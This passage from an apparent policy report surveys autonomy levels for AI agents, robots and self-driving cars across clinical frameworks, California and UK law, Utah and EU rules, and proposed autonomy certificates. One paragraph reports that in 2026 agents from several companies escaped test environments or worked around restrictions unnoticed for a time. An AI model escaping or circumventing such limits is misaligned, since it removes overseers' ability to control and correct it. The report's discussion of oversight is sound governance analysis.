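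Liu and Liu propose the scheme but have not yet tested it. They apply it to documented systems and hypothetical cases, but only to show how the classification works. They call for independent evaluation of whether raters agree, how much work the scheme creates and how it affects patient care.

In *Governing Embodied AI in Clinical Care* (2026), Liu and Liu extend the idea to machines that touch patients. A machine must be competent, but how well people could recover from its failure limits what it may do. Recovery depends on whether someone can detect the failure, interrupt it, reverse or treat its effects, and contain the harm. If a nurse could not stop a robot halfway through turning a patient in bed, the hospital should restrict it, redesign it or refuse permission, even if the robot had a perfect record. No number of successful trials can offset this kind of limit, which also still needs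 testing.

### How levels enter the law

In California, the SAE level of a car changes what its manufacturer must do. A manufacturer applying with a Level 3 system must report failures that affected the driving, because a person in the driver's seat must be ready to take over. A manufacturer applying with a Level 4 or 5 system must report cases in which a car became stuck. Since July 2026, makers of light vehicles at these two levels have also been required to have staff who answer calls from the emergency services within 30 seconds, because there may be nobody in the car to talk to.

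When a vehicle has no driver, the police also need someone else to hold responsible for a traffic violation. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) explains that officers can now issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance", and the manufacturer must respond to it within 72 hours.

Instead of numbered levels, Britain uses two modes, with or without a "user-in-charge". 39 Essex Chambers' *The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024* explains that the government must state which mode applies to each authorised feature, and in which places and circumstances it counts as self-driving. Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a user-in-charge is someone who is in a position to control the car but is not controlling it, and who commits no offence through the way the car drives. According to Slaughter and May's *The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 becomes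 law in the UK*, the company that put the car forward for authorisation has general responsibility for ensuring that it continues to meet the self-driving test.

The user's immunity ends once the car has asked them to take over and the time allowed has run out. It does not cover unpaid tolls, or a user who tampers with the car to use the feature where it is not authorised. Carrilho reported in September 2026 that the government was aiming to implement the Act in 2027.

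The British rule makes it fairly clear who is to blame, but it does not make anyone better at taking over the driving. Legal responsibility can return quickly to a person who has had no reason to watch the road, which is when we would expect the worst performance, based on research on automation failures.

Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes a draft law that would draw similar distinctions in medicine. A Utah state office posted the draft in November. An "assistive" system takes no clinical action until a licensed provider decides. A "directive" system may act before the provider's review, as long as it follows an approved protocol. A system is "integrated autonomous" if it diagnoses, treats or prescribes and no provider meaningfully reviews its output. The draft defines meaningful review as a provider's evaluation of "the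 specific output for the specific individual" before the patient receives it. This definition excludes approval of a general protocol, much as Liu and Liu's boundary between A2 and A3 does.

A model bill from the Cicero Institute, a policy group, is much more permissive. Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026) explains that a company could get a two-year provisional licence for AI that treats patients without supervision of each case. If the state did not decide within 90 days, the licence would issue automatically on the company's sworn statement. The AI could therefore be promoted without the evidence that should come first, simply because the state missed a deadline. To move beyond the provisional licence, the company would have to match a reasonably careful human provider. Earlier versions of the bill failed to pass in Idaho and Iowa.

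The EU's AI Act has no numbered levels of autonomy, but *Article 14* requires human oversight of high-risk systems to be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". The people responsible must be able, as appropriate, to understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it safely. The rule is more exact for certain remote biometric identification systems. Their users may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with possible exceptions for the police and border control.

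As of December 2026, Article 14 does not apply. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), the rules for high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as screening job applicants, apply from 2 December 2027. The rules for high-risk AI in products that other EU laws already regulate apply from 2 August 2028. The EU postponed the dates partly because technical standards were late, and by October it had published only one, on quality management. A company preparing for Article 14 therefore cannot yet look up how much oversight a given degree of autonomy requires. The refund agent would probably not count as high-risk.

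### Autonomy certificates

The autonomy certificates that Feng and colleagues propose would give such a company more specific information by stating the highest of their five levels at which an agent may operate with a given model, prompts and tools in a given environment. The issuer could be a government agency such as the UK AI Security Institute, a nonprofit such as METR, or a for-profit company. A private issuer might be quicker, but it would have a reason to be lenient if developers paid it and could choose a different one.

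The developer would submit a working agent and an "autonomy case" containing evidence that the agent behaves at the stated level and no higher. The issuer would then run its own private tests. A new tool or environment could invalidate the certificate, although renewal might be quick after a small change. Other agents could also read the certificate, which would help developers combine agents. A team of only Level 1 agents would stall because they would all be waiting for instructions. Level 5 agents might communicate so little that people could hardly steer or audit them.

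The proposed test is less convincing. The agent first works alone, then gets more and more help from a person or another AI until it passes a set share of the tasks. The least help it needs to pass determines its level. But this partly measures capability, which Feng and colleagues otherwise keep separate from autonomy. A clumsy agent that never consults anyone would fail when working alone and might get a low level, although it is the sort of agent that needs a cap. A better test would also record what the agent does without permission, whether or not it succeeds.

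### Whether anyone should build fully autonomous agents

Mitchell and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, reject the top level, full autonomy, by which they mean systems that can write and run their own code beyond limits set in advance. They argue that the more control people give up to an agent, the greater the risks to people. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails*, a guide for hospital leaders, lends this some support, warning that when agents act by themselves, failures are faster, harder to trace and more likely to cause further harm before anyone notices.

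*A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* points out that clinical risk may not rise in proportion to autonomy, because it also depends on how invasive and reversible a procedure is. Similarly, an agent that pays £15 refunds unsupervised is probably safer than one that deletes patient records after a person hurriedly clicks to approve.

A stronger objection to banning the top level is that the ban might mainly produce agents with supervisors in name only. Feng and colleagues observe that an agent that needs one simple approval to succeed carries much the same risk as one that needs none, and most testers in Anthropic's experiment approved a dangerous command.

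Removing the person can also improve results if the cases are well chosen. In *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare*, Jia, Evans and Porter (2025) propose that an AI act alone on a defined subset of patients and support clinicians with the others. They expect this to perform better than existing ways of combining people and AI, and it might save clinicians' time. It would also prevent people from overriding a machine that was right, provided the criteria for choosing the patients are sound.

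A ban on developing fully autonomous agents would also be difficult in practice. The same agent can work at any of Feng and colleagues' five levels, so autonomy is often a setting, and the ban would have to apply to everyone who can switch off the approval prompts.

These replies are good reasons to let agents act without approval within enforced limits, but not to remove the limits. Part of the dispute is about definitions. Even at HAIF's Tier 4, the refund agent would not be fully autonomous in Mitchell and colleagues' sense, because the payment system would still block large refunds. But it would be at Feng and colleagues' Level 5 if people could only watch it or switch it off. Level 5 on Reavis's scale also includes setting goals, and Reavis considers that level unfit for companies today because the necessary controls do not exist.

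The remaining disagreement is about whether limits will hold against a capable agent. In 2026, agents from several companies got out of test environments or worked around restrictions, and their developers often found out late. These incidents make Mitchell and colleagues' conclusion hard to reject for now for agents with broad access, but it is too strong for an agent that can do at most £1,000 of damage in a day.

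### Why a higher level can look like progress

On most scales the numbers rise with autonomy, so a move from 3 to 4 looks like an improvement. Most tests of agents add to this impression because, as Feng and colleagues note, they measure how accurately an agent completes tasks by itself. Removing a reviewer also lowers the next month's wage bill, while the mistakes the reviewer would have caught may appear much later. Vendors also have reasons to exaggerate how autonomous their products are. According to Carrilho, Britain's Act creates offences to stop companies from misleadingly marketing driver assistance as self-driving.

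Several recent proposals resist the pressure toward more autonomy. The dentistry framework warns against treating more autonomy as better clinical design, and Liu and Liu accept that A1 or A2 may remain the right level. Zhai (2026), in *From digital servitude to AI residents*, describes an agent that would stay well short of full autonomy. It would prepare low-risk, standardised work, with links to sources, for a clinician to review, and the system would deliberately slow the clinician down at high-risk points.

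The refund agent shows how a company can judge a promotion by its results. If the agent gets 0.5 percent of refunds wrong, moving it from Tier 2 to Tier 3 saves £40 a week in checking and lets through about £12 more in wrong refunds, a net gain of about £28. If its record later qualified it for Tier 4 and the chain replaced the weekly sample with an audit every three months, that would save at most another £10 a week. But if the error rate then jumped to 5 percent, the fault could go undetected for 13 weeks and cost £1,950, which is nearly four years of the extra saving. The chain would do better to leave the agent at Tier 3.
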